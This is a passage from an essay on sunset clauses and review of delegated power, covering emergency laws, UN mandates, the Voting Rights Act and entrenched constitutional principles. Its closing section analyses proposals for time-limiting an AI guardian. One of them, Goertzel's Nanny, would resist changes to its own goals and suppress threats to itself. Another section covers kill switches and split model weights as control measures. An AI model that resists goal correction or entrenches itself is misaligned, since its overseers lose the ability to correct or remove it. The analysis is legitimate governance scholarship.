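The act therefore ended much as its supporters had promised, unlike most of the American emergencies, but the expiry date was only part of the reason. By 2022 most adults had been vaccinated, and many of the government's own members of Parliament wanted the restrictions gone. Some of the powers had also been little used or badly used. Prosecutors reviewed the charges police had brought under the detention power in its first year and found that all of them were wrong.

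The harshest restrictions also lay outside the act. Ministers imposed the lockdowns in England mainly through regulations under a 1984 public health law, which has no expiry date. Even after the Coronavirus Act ended, a later government could order another lockdown without asking Parliament for a new power.

### What makes a review effective

Molloy and colleagues blame the failures of sunset clauses in emergency laws on poor drafting and weak links between expiry and review. They recommend that a sunset clause state exactly what expires and on what calendar date. Canada's 2001 counter-terrorism law instead set the expiry at the end of the fifteenth day on which Parliament sat after 31 December 2006, a date few citizens could have worked out.

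They want the law to require a review before any renewal, and to settle several matters in advance.

- **Questions.** The law should state what the review must examine, so that reviewers cannot avoid the contentious parts. A climate law in Tasmania, for example, requires its reviewers to say whether the law is meeting its aims and whether its targets need further legislation.
- **Reviewer.** The agency that uses a power has the best data but also a reason to present itself well. For sensitive laws, Molloy and colleagues favor an independent reviewer.
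- **Timing.** The review should come when there is enough evidence to judge the law, often after three to five years.
- **Follow-up.** Parliament should receive the findings and take an active part in the decision.

Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that the reports on the Coronavirus Act gave minimal detail and did not cover the powers' effects on equality or human rights. Molloy and colleagues also suggest that six months may have been too long between reviews of such sweeping powers. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to wait for evidence. In an emergency, a legislature may have to choose between a prompt review and a well-informed one.

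They draw their conclusions from examples and do not compare what happened to laws with and without these features. One of their examples also shows that requiring an independent report does not ensure legislators will read it or have time to discuss it. Britain's law on restricting terrorism suspects requires an independent reviewer to report every year, as they recommend, yet a Commons committee spent only 32 minutes on whether to renew it for five years.

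### The reverse veto

The length of a United Nations mandate can decide which country controls its future. A Security Council decision on a mission needs votes in favor from nine of the 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A permanent member can abstain without blocking the decision.

The Security Council usually needs a new resolution to end an open-ended one, and any permanent member can veto it. In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto". *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) gives the sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Other countries wanted to ease them, but the United States could prevent it.

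An expiry date replaces the reverse veto with an ordinary veto on renewal. Suppose all the permanent members are willing to use their vetoes, and enough other members support whatever resolution comes up.

| Wishes of the permanent members | Open-ended mandate | Expiring mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Four want to keep the mission, one wants to end it | Continues | Ends |
| One wants to keep the mission, four want to end it | Continues | Ends |

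The number of countries on each side makes no difference. Supporters of a mission should therefore want an open-ended mandate, and doubters should want one with an expiry date. An expiry date can also persuade a doubtful member to allow the mission to start.

Galbraith adds that the people who carry out an expiring mandate have reason to heed the concerns of every permanent member, since each can veto its renewal. That may restrain a mission that is overstepping its mandate, but it may also make a mission reluctant to report abuses by a permanent member's ally.

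A refusal to renew a mandate may have little to do with the mission, as happened in Macedonia. In the 1990s the UN kept troops there to stop the wars in the rest of Yugoslavia from spreading. In January 1999 Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. In February China vetoed the renewal, saying the situation was stable enough for the troops to leave. The mission closed within days, and that spring the war in neighboring Kosovo drove hundreds of thousands of refugees into Macedonia.

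### Kosovo, Cyprus and Lebanon

The UN mission in Kosovo has an open-ended mandate. In June 1999, after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, the Security Council set up a UN administration to govern the territory for an initial 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the mission shrank as Kosovo's own government took over most of its work. The mission's legal authority to administer the territory has not changed. The United States has called for the mission to wind down, but Russia, which does not recognize Kosovo, can veto any resolution to close it.

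The Security Council sent peacekeepers to Cyprus in March 1964 for three months, to prevent fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. It has renewed the mission ever since, mostly for six months at a time and lately for a year. That makes over 100 renewals, and any permanent member could have blocked each one. If each of the five had been even 1% likely to block any given renewal, the mission would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 of them (0.99^500). The mission has survived because no permanent member has seen enough reason to end it. That is weak evidence that it is still useful, since the renewals may also have let the parties live with a divided island instead of settling the dispute.

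The peacekeeping force in Lebanon, known as UNIFIL, dates from 1978. By the summer of 2025 the United States wanted to close it. The US government and Israel accused the force of failing to stop the armed group Hezbollah from building up its weapons in southern Lebanon. France, which drafts the Security Council's resolutions on Lebanon, wanted the force to continue for longer. In August the council voted unanimously to extend the mandate "for a final time" until 31 December 2026 and then withdraw the troops (UN 2025).

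The vote was unanimous, but Council members disagreed about ending the mission. L'Orient Today's *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission until end 2026* reports that the American representative called the vote a "historic moment", while China implicitly blamed the United States for making the renewal the last. Without an agreement the mandate would have expired within days, so the mission's supporters accepted a fixed end date in return for 16 more months. If the mandate had been open-ended, France or China could have kept the force in place by vetoing any resolution to end it.

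The date has not changed since then. In September 2026 Lebanon's ambassador asked the UN to reconsider what he called a "premature" withdrawal (Massoud, *Lebanon urges UN to reconsider 'premature' Unifil withdrawal*, 2026). In a statement reported on 20 November, all 15 Security Council members reaffirmed their support for the force but announced no extension. When asked whether members supported it beyond December, the council's president replied, "I will not comment on that" (Naharnet, *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon*, 2026). Lebanon was still pressing for a new UN force to replace it, according to a report published the same day (Kossaify, *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*, 2026). On 3 December the mandate was still due to expire at the end of the month, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (*31 декабря мандат миротворческой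 миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан*, 2026).

The end of the Lebanon mission counts as deliberate, because the council set the date 16 months ahead and allowed time to withdraw. It is harder to say whether the force deserved to end. The American complaint was at least about the mission's performance, unlike China's quarrel with Macedonia. But Lebanon wanted the troops to stay, and it had no veto.

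### Ending a resolution when a condition is met

Galbraith suggests a "trigger termination", which avoids both fixed dates and the reverse veto. The resolution names a party that can end all or part of it and sets the conditions, including what that party must find and how long termination takes.

The council used this device in 2015 for the nuclear deal with Iran. The resolution lifted sanctions, but any state in the deal could report what it believed was a serious breach by another party. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed that the move was lawful.

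The United States had tried to use the trigger in August 2020, but most council members rejected the attempt because the country had left the deal in 2018. No state still in the deal used it until 2025, which fits Galbraith's prediction that states would seldom do so because of the political consequences. She argues that the council should use the device more often but usually require more than one state to act. The standard is the weak point because "believes" leaves the judgment almost entirely to the state that wants the resolution to end, which offers little protection against a pretext.

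### The UN's review of its own mandates

Peacekeeping missions are a small share of the UN's work. In UN usage, a mandate is any task that member states assign by resolution, from running a mission to writing a yearly report. The main UN bodies have passed more than 40,000 resolutions since 1946. In 2025 the UN reviewed its mandates as part of UN80, a reform program for its 80th anniversary. The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025) reports that about 86% of active mandates have no sunset clause or termination review, and that over 30% of the topics on the General Assembly's 1990 agenda were still on it in 2024.

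The 86% figure shows how few mandates have a built-in end, but it does not measure how many are useless. A missing end date also matters far less for a yearly report than for a power to govern territory. Expiry dates might not help much, because member states already revisit mandates regularly and mostly continue them. Secretary-General António Guterres complained that they discuss the same mandates every year "often with only marginal changes to existing texts", according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025). A December 2025 interim report by a working group of member states (UN, 2025) also described automatic renewal "through inertia rather than deliberate decision".

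UN staff cannot end mandates themselves. The UN's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) leaves creating, reviewing and retiring them entirely to member states. On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 to adopt principles for all three stages, according to IPS's *UN80* (2026). The vote commits states to a better process, but each old mandate still has supporters who would have to agree to drop it. A critic who writes as casquebleu, in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, doubts that the review will save much, arguing that mandates do not cause duplication within the UN.

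### Who renews the power

An American president declares an emergency, uses the powers and then decides each year whether to renew it. A new president takes a fresh look at the emergency but has the same interest in keeping the powers available. The yearly deadline therefore ends emergencies that presidents no longer need but does little about those they want to keep.

In Britain, ministers used the Coronavirus Act's powers and the House of Commons voted on them, but this separation was limited because ministers led the Commons majority and could expect to win every vote. In practice, ministers decided when to cut back the act, although the prospect of another debate with their own critics may have encouraged them to do so.

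UN peacekeepers have no vote on their own mandate, so an expiry date can end a mission that its commanders and host country want to keep. But keeping peacekeepers out of the decision does not make it fair or well informed. The Security Council's permanent members suffer little if a mission closes too early, and they may use the vote to settle other disputes. In the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, the same arrangement mostly leaves old mandates in place, because few states gain enough from ending one to fight for it.

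If the protector could renew its own inspection power by publishing a notice, it would probably keep every part it considered useful. If every community could veto renewal, one community could end inspections everywhere for an unrelated reason, as China did with the troops in Macedonia. Caron proposed letting a large majority of the Security Council end a resolution, with no permanent member able to block it. A similar rule for the protector would let most communities withdraw an implementing power without giving any one of them control. But a majority could also keep a power that the protector used mainly against a few unpopular communities, so those communities would need some other protection.

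## How legal systems review some provisions and leave others in force

One way to protect those communities is to exempt the minimum protections from the renewal vote and require renewal only for the powers that implement them. Several legal systems have made a similar distinction between provisions that come up for review and provisions that stay in force. The case for this distinction is clearest where legislators did not make it and a law that protected people reached its expiry date.

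### When a protection lapses

The US ban on certain assault weapons, and on magazines holding more than ten rounds, expired on 13 September 2004. That March, the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to extend it for ten years, as an amendment to a bill that would have shielded gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and it failed by 90 votes to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the House never voted on one, so the ban lapsed, whereas a permanent ban would have stayed in force.

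It is harder to say how much harm the lapse did. Christopher Koper, who studied the ban for the Justice Department's research arm, concluded in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004) that the effects of renewing it were likely to be "small at best", as The Washington Times (2004) reported. The law exempted weapons made before 1994, and critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* argued that the features defining a banned weapon were largely cosmetic. On the day the law expired, the Violence Policy Center (2004), a gun-control group, complained that manufacturers had made over a million slightly altered weapons since 1994 and that renewal alone would have done little to stop them.

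Koper also thought it was too early to judge the law, because the stock of exempted weapons and magazines would take years to run down. Ten years was too short to test a law that works by letting old equipment wear out.

Later research suggests that the lapse of the federal assault weapons ban caused harm, though how much is uncertain. HealthDay's *Federal Assault Weapons Ban Could Have Stopped 38 Mass Shootings Since 2005* (2024) describes a study that gives 38 as the upper estimate. Mass shootings are rare enough that a few events could change the result. *Cross-Border Spillover* (2013), by Arindrajit Dube, Oeindrila Dube and Omar García-Ponce, uses a better comparison. California had its own ban, so the federal lapse changed little there, while assault weapons became easier to buy in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico. Homicides in Mexico, whose residents had no vote in Congress, rose more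 after 2004 in municipalities near those three states than in municipalities near California.

Lapses of federal flood insurance have been shorter. Lenders must require flood insurance for most mortgages in high-risk areas, and this rule has no expiry date. But when Congress misses the deadline to renew the National Flood Insurance Program, which provides most of the cover, the program cannot issue new policies to buyers who still need them.

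The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* (2025) lists eight lapses since 2010, the longest lasting 43 days in autumn 2025. For June 2010, it gives an estimate of over 1,400 home sales cancelled or delayed each day. The number matches one in the National Association of Realtors' *Lapses of the National Flood Insurance Program Jeopardize Home Sales*. The association represents estate agents, who lose money when sales fall through. In its survey, 6% of agents reported at least one delayed or cancelled sale, and the association scaled this up to 46,886 sales in 33 days, or 1,421 a day.

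The association then checked this against a second estimate of 1,332 a day. But it based that estimate on the number of homes normally sold in flood zones, so the figure includes the sales a lapse could affect, whether or not the lapse affected them.

A short lapse probably does much less harm than these figures suggest. The National Association of Realtors' *Understanding the Impact of the National Flood Insurance Program on Home Buyers* explains that regulators let ordinary loans close if the buyer has applied for a policy, which takes effect once Congress restores the program's authority. Loans that federal agencies insure or guarantee, about a fifth of home purchases, still need a policy in force. That would be about 270 of the 1,360 daily sales that depend on the program, or roughly 11,700 over the 43-day lapse in 2025. Some of those buyers could take over the seller's policy or buy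 a private one. These numbers are rough, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted in an earlier version of its paper that nobody had analyzed the 2010 and 2011 lapses in detail.

Congress usually repairs a lapse by backdating the renewal, as it did in November 2025. Backdating cannot revive a sale that fell through, and it could not undo violence suffered while a protection had lapsed. Despite the deadlines, Congress has not settled the program's future. It passed 34 short extensions between the autumn of 2017 and November 2025. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026, according to *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026), published by the National Association of Home Builders.

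### A permanent ban and a temporary check

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 permanently bans racial discrimination in voting throughout the country. Section 5, the Act's strongest means of enforcing that ban, was temporary and applied to places with a record of keeping Black citizens from voting. Before a county there could close a polling place, for example, it had to convince the Attorney General or a federal court in Washington that the change would not discriminate. Under section 2, a county can close the polling place first, and voters who object have to sue and prove their case.

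A formula in section 4 determined which places needed advance approval. It applied to states and counties that used a literacy test or similar device in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults were registered or had voted in that year's presidential election. The formula covered most of the Deep South without naming it. The approval requirement was to last five years, and Congress renewed it four times.

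| Year | New term | Coverage formula | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 5 years | Added 1968 data | Suspended literacy tests nationwide |
| 1975 | 7 years | Added 1972 data and covered language minorities | Banned literacy tests permanently |
| 1982 | 25 years | Unchanged | Widened section 2 |
| 2006 | 25 years | Unchanged | Reversed two court rulings that had narrowed section 5 |

In 1982 the approaching expiry of section 5 helped to strengthen the permanent ban in section 2. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had read section 2 as covering only intentional discrimination, which is hard to prove. Congress needed to pass a bill to renew section 5, and it used that bill to extend section 2 to rules with discriminatory results. If the renewal had failed, section 2 would have stayed in force as the Court had read it.

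The coverage formula fared worse. Congress added newer data in 1970 and 1975 but stopped when it moved to 25-year terms. In 2006 the House rejected, by 318 votes to 96, an amendment that would have based coverage on the three latest presidential elections. Any new formula would have freed some places and put others under federal supervision, so it could have reduced support for renewal. Congress reviewed the law seriously and gathered about 15,000 pages of evidence. Much of it was about whether discrimination persisted in the places already covered, and the review largely passed over which places should be covered. Congress then renewed section 5 by 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate.

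That omission led five of the nine Supreme Court justices to hold, in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), that the formula was unconstitutional because it no longer reflected current conditions. Chief Justice John Roberts cited Mississippi, where 6.7% of eligible Black citizens were registered to vote in 1965 and 76.1% in 2004, a higher rate than among white citizens. Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that the approval requirement had helped cause the improvement, and that the Justice Department had blocked over 700 voting changes between 1982 and 2006. The Court left section 5 in force, but without a formula it applies to almost no jurisdictions.

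Section 2 remained in force, but it is a slower remedy. Within hours of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked under section 5 the year before. In 2016, after Texas had enforced the law for three years, an appeals court found that it had a discriminatory effect and so violated section 2. In *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (2019), Desmond Ang used the 1975 extension of coverage to estimate that advance approval raised turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run, mainly through lasting gains among minority voters.

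Congress could write a new formula, and the House passed bills to do so in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither. Opponents of advance approval, who had to defeat a renewal before 2013, now need only prevent a new law.

Although the ban in section 2 of the Voting Rights Act is permanent, judges can still narrow what it covers. The Supreme Court upheld its usual reading of section 2 in 2023, in a case about Alabama. But on 29 April 2026, six justices decided the other way in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after a federal court found that its earlier map violated the Act. The justices ruled that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

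Reporters disagreed about how much of section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was left. Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) reported that the Court had stopped short of gutting it. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) described section 2 as intact, but added that the decision "all but guts" the act. The text of section 2 is unchanged, and the dispute is over what it now forbids.

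Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* argues that, for redistricting, the Court has turned section 2 back into a ban on purposeful discrimination, the reading Congress rejected in 1982. The article is openly hostile to the ruling, but Justice Elena Kagan's dissent supports this argument. She wrote that states can now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power", according to the news site NOTUS.

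Congress could try to restore the wider test, as it did in 1982, but it no longer has a deadline that would push it to act. Although section 5 is due to expire in 2031, it now covers almost no one, so few members will feel that they must pass a renewal that could also repair section 2.

Keeping the ban separate from the temporary power protected it from the renewal votes, and in 1982 even helped it. But the separation could not protect the ban from the Court, and voters kept a right that was harder to enforce once advance approval ended.

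### Asking voters whether to reopen everything

Fourteen US state constitutions require a vote at fixed intervals on whether to hold a constitutional convention. This is the American practice closest to Jefferson's proposal for expiring constitutions. Five states hold the vote every ten years, Michigan every 16 and the other eight every 20 (Dinan 2022, *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*). If voters say no, the existing constitution stays in force.

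Voters last called a convention this way in Rhode Island in 1984. Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral* records that the convention put 14 amendments on the ballot in 1986. Voters rejected one that would have imposed a strict anti-abortion rule. The delegates could reopen a sensitive question, but the final decision belonged to voters.

None of the votes since then has led to a convention. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 36 between 1986 and 2022. Yes votes outnumbered no votes in only two, Hawaii's in 1996 (50.6%) and Maryland's in 2010 (54.4%). In both states the legislature argued that a convention needed a majority of everyone who had voted in the election, including people who skipped the question.

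| State and year | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2017 | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| Hawaii, 2018 | 25.6% | 74.4% |
| Iowa, 2020 | 29.4% | 70.6% |
| Alaska, 2022 | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| New Hampshire, 2022 | 33.9% | 66.1% |
| Missouri, 2022 | 32.3% | 67.7% |

In 2024, Rhode Island voters again refused to call a constitutional convention, and Michigan voters did the same on 3 November 2026. The Associated Press called the Michigan result with 15% of votes counted, 75.5% of them against, according to Dailey (2026), in *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*.

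Oklahoma's constitution requires the state to ask voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention, but officials have not asked since 1970. In 1994 voters rejected a proposal to remove the requirement, and the legislature continued to ignore it.

There is good evidence that fear of reopening the whole constitution drives organized opposition to a convention. In Michigan, business, labor and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million on the no campaign (House, 2026, *Michigan elections*). They warned that a convention could overturn provisions voters had approved, such as the 2022 amendment on abortion access. The campaign's page, Protect MI Constitution's *Vote NO on Proposal 1*, told voters that "Every article is on the table" and compared a convention to Pandora's box.

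The coalition ranged from Planned Parenthood, which had the 2022 amendment to defend, to Right to Life of Michigan, which had opposed that amendment. Right to Life might have welcomed a chance to remove the amendment, so its opposition to an open-ended revision suggests that it feared losing more than it could gain.

The evidence about ordinary voters is less direct. On the day they rejected a convention, Michigan voters approved a ballot measure restricting campaign spending by utilities and government contractors, so they were willing to change the law when they could see the change in advance. In New York, early polls in 2017 found more support than opposition for a convention, but support collapsed after public employees' unions warned that a convention could take away their pension protections.

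Opponents of a Michigan constitutional convention also objected to the cost, which they put at nearly $80 million, and to partisan delegates working behind closed doors. Any of these arguments could have moved voters. WCMU's *Michigan voters to decide if it's time for a constitutional convention* (2026) quotes an interviewee who gives caution as only one reason voters have repeatedly refused to call a convention.

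Voters may also need conventions less than they once did. New Hampshire accounts for most of the 25 conventions that Dinan traces to compulsory votes. Until 1964 its legislature could not propose amendments, so a voter there who wanted any change to the constitution had to support a convention. Most states now offer ways to amend one provision at a time without a convention. Fear of reopening the whole constitution is therefore probably the main reason that groups fund campaigns against conventions, but only part of the reason that those campaigns win.

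Tennessee avoided the problem in 1971 by calling a convention solely to decide how to classify property for taxation. Texas limits some of its agency reviews in a similar way. Dinan studied 82 conventions that legislatures chose to call and found that legislators were more willing to call one when they could control its agenda or membership. But the people who set the agenda can also keep their own powers off it.

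The periodic votes have posed almost no risk to existing protections, because refusing a convention leaves them all in place. But the votes have led to little review. Voters can choose only between opening every provision to revision and opening none, and no vote has led to a convention for four decades.

### Principles beyond amendment

Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, goes further and protects some principles from any amendment. Two-thirds of each chamber can change most of the text, and they have done so more than 60 times. But they may not change the principles in Article 1, which protects human dignity, or Article 20, which makes Germany a democratic and social federal state under the rule of law. They also may not abolish the division into states or the states' basic role in legislation.

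The drafters had seen a two-thirds vote destroy a constitution. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The government had already arrested or driven out the Communist members. The act was due to expire after four years, but a Nazi-controlled parliament extended it in 1937 and 1939. The expiry date gave no protection once the people who held the power also controlled its renewal.

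Unamendable clauses have since become common. The constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai found them in more than half of the constitutions adopted between 1989 and 2013.

Melissa Schwartzberg, a political theorist, argues against such entrenchment in *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007). She holds that the power to change the law is central to democracy, because people make mistakes and need a way to correct them. Making a clause unamendable treats one generation's judgment as beyond error. It also doesn't stop the law from changing, because people still dispute what the clause means. The power to settle those disputes moves from elected legislators to judges, whom voters cannot easily overrule.

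American history includes attempts to entrench mistakes. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress end the import of enslaved people. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment to protect slavery in the states from every later amendment, but too few states ratified it. Unlike the 1861 amendment, the 1808 clause had a time limit, and Congress banned these imports from the first day the Constitution allowed. A provision can therefore be safe from amendment for a period and open to change afterwards.

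Defenders of entrenchment reply that a democracy can correct its errors only while people can vote, speak and oppose the government, so a majority that abolishes those rights also takes that power from later generations. They add that the legislature holds its power to amend on behalf of the people, who can still replace the whole constitution. Under Article 146, for example, Germany's Basic Law ends when the people freely adopt a new constitution, although scholars dispute whether the protected principles would bind the new constitution's drafters.

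This reply is convincing for a short list of conditions that self-government depends on, but it doesn't justify a long list or detailed rules for applying one. Schwartzberg's point about judges remains strong even for a short list, and the German cases support it.

The Federal Constitutional Court has never used Article 79(3) to strike down an amendment, and it has given legislators a good deal of room. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that let the state intercept letters and calls without telling the target or allowing a challenge in the ordinary courts. Three of the eight judges dissented. In 2004 it upheld an amendment that let police bug homes, but struck down much of the law implementing the amendment, because human dignity requires the state to leave the most intimate part of private life alone.

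Judges have also expanded what the protected principles require. In 2010 the court held that human dignity, together with the principle of the social state, entitles everyone to the minimum needed for a decent existence. It let parliament set the amount but required a transparent method of calculation. Many people would welcome this result, but voters can't easily reverse it, because even a constitutional amendment can't change the principles behind it.

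An unamendable clause can also fail completely if judges refuse to apply it. The Honduran constitution barred presidents from a second term and prohibited any amendment of that rule. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, and the sitting president won re-election in 2017.

### Where the separations gave way

Germany's separation of protected principles from revisable provisions has held best. The principles have survived since 1949, while legislators have kept revising the provisions around them. The periodic convention votes have protected existing rights just as well but have almost never led to a review. The Voting Rights Act was reviewed, sometimes thoroughly, but still lost most of its force.

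The act failed in two ways that a protector's designers would have to guard against. First, its permanent ban depended on a temporary means of enforcement, and nothing equally quick was ready when that means stopped working. If the protector's power to inspect computers ended, for example, a ban on torturing simulated minds might remain in force while nobody could detect a violation. Second, legislators renewed the temporary power without updating the rule about where it applied, which gave the power's opponents a strong case in court.

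None of these separations removed the other danger, which is that judges can change a permanent provision by interpreting it. American judges narrowed a permanent protection, Honduran judges set one aside, and German judges widened one. If the protector had the final say on what counts as torture, it could extend an unamendable floor without asking anyone, and the communities could not vote to undo the change. The power to interpret the floor would therefore need review even if the floor itself did not.

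## Proposals to limit a powerful AI guardian in time

Writers on AI have proposed several guardians that resemble the protector. A sunset clause must specify when a power ends, who may renew it and what happens if nobody does. None of the main proposals specifies all three.

### A nanny with a 200-year term

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed a guardian that would rule temporarily. He feared that advancing technology would let small groups do ever more damage with less money and skill. He wanted an AI to keep order while people worked out how to reach a good Singularity, a transformation of the world by machines far more intelligent than humans. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots, and its programmed goals would include four limits.

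- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence.
- It must avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- It must stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its goals.

Goertzel calls the 200-year figure "somewhat arbitrary". The handover would replace one ruling AI with another, so humans would regain control only if the successor gave it to them. The Nanny must also prevent any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals. A more intelligent AI could be such a threat, so people could probably build the successor only if the Nanny let them.

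If, after 200 years, nobody knew how to reach a good Singularity, Goertzel suggests relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. He doesn't say who would decide. He concedes that if people found the answer after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. He also imagines someone noticing a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo, and responds only "Oops." The term limits how long a bad Nanny could rule but gives people no way to remove it sooner.

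Goertzel did not treat the time limit as essential. In a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever.

According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals reliably stay good for people. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build, because it would not have to keep its goals stable while making itself vastly more intelligent. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, the 200-year term would help little, since the designers would have to get almost everything right before it began.

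### A starting point that can be replaced

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act only where those improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, called this an "initial dynamic", a first process meant to find out what should replace it, which might be another AI, a legislature or a constitution. The process has no end date, because it would give way whenever humanity's improved wishes favored something else. If those wishes were against the whole project, the AI would shut down.

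Yudkowsky warned against starting with steps that people could not reverse. If the AI carried out each person's improved wishes separately, humanity would have no common process for changing the arrangement. A collective process could still choose to leave people to their separate wishes. He saw a similar problem in rules that require compromise, since people would have to compromise on how to get rid of them. A protector's designers would face the same problem if they required a large majority for every change, including a change to that requirement.

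Yudkowsky also considered having a person check the AI's predicted outcome before anyone irrevocably started it. This "Last Judge", someone known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky was unsure about the idea. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists, he thought, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The Last Judge would act only once, so it is a condition for starting the AI, not a periodic review.

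Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal. The AI itself would predict what people would want, so a wrong prediction could look exactly like consent.

### A small authority with no term

The proposal closest to the protector comes from a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Alexander imagines a new group of islands where like-minded people found communities under any rules they like. A central authority, UniGov, takes on a few tasks.

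1. It stops communities from invading each other.
2. It stops one community from harming others through, for example, carbon emissions.
3. It protects each community from media that it doesn't want.
4. It guarantees everyone the right to leave, with free transport.
5. It enforces strict laws on child-rearing and teaches every child a class about the other communities.
6. It taxes people who enjoy a high-tax community's schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

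Alexander writes that UniGov "does very very little", but he quickly adds to its duties, with a good reason each time. For example, the right to leave means little to a child who has never heard of anywhere else, so UniGov puts a teacher in every community. Its mandate grows without any abuse of power, and Alexander sets no term or review that would let the communities reconsider it.

Alexander relies instead on people's freedom to move. A community that oppresses its workers will lose them to a better one. This restrains the communities but not UniGov, which has authority over all of them. He also doubts that people would move much in the real world, since very few Americans go abroad to live under policies they prefer.

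### Interim agreements

Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system, began under temporary terms and later adopted quite different ones. Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, thinks this is a promising model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match the best humans at nearly all economically useful mental work.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. In return, it promised to negotiate definitive terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and moved management of the system from an American company to Intelsat itself.

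The promise worked more like a review clause than a sunset clause, because the interim terms stayed in force until the new ones took effect, four years after the talks began. American negotiators had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible, but the terms changed anyway, partly because everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink and the Europeans' bargaining position to improve.

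Forethought points out that if the American lead in AI were growing, the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence. A superintelligent protector could be in an even stronger position, because the communities might depend on it more each year and would then have less power to insist on new terms than when they created it.

Intelsat's members had also fixed some principles that the definitive terms had to respect, including a single global system open to all states. The final agreements kept that language but added a procedure for setting up separate systems. Reviewers can thus weaken a principle considerably without changing its wording.

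Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, though Forethought expects some of the details to be wrong. Definitive arrangements would replace the interim ones within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no rule for a missed deadline. Votes would depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52%, and treaty amendments would need two-thirds of the vote. If the definitive terms counted as an amendment, the United States could keep the interim terms by voting no.

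The proposal also includes checks that don't depend on a date. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centers. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the reason for making such an arrangement temporary. The first AGI project might grow into a world government, and a good one is very hard to design. Forethought expects people to design a better one after more thought and "with the help of AGI and ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

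Other proposals would set limits that last until a condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Such a ban continues by default, unlike a power under a conditional sunset.

### Oversight during "the current phase"

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, concerns AI that people already use. It generally puts safety first when a model's aims conflict. Lawfare, a legal publication, summarizes this as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI "during the current phase of development". That wording makes the priority temporary but gives no date or test for when the phase ends. Anthropic gives safety priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values,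 so a natural test would be reliable evidence that a model's values are sound.

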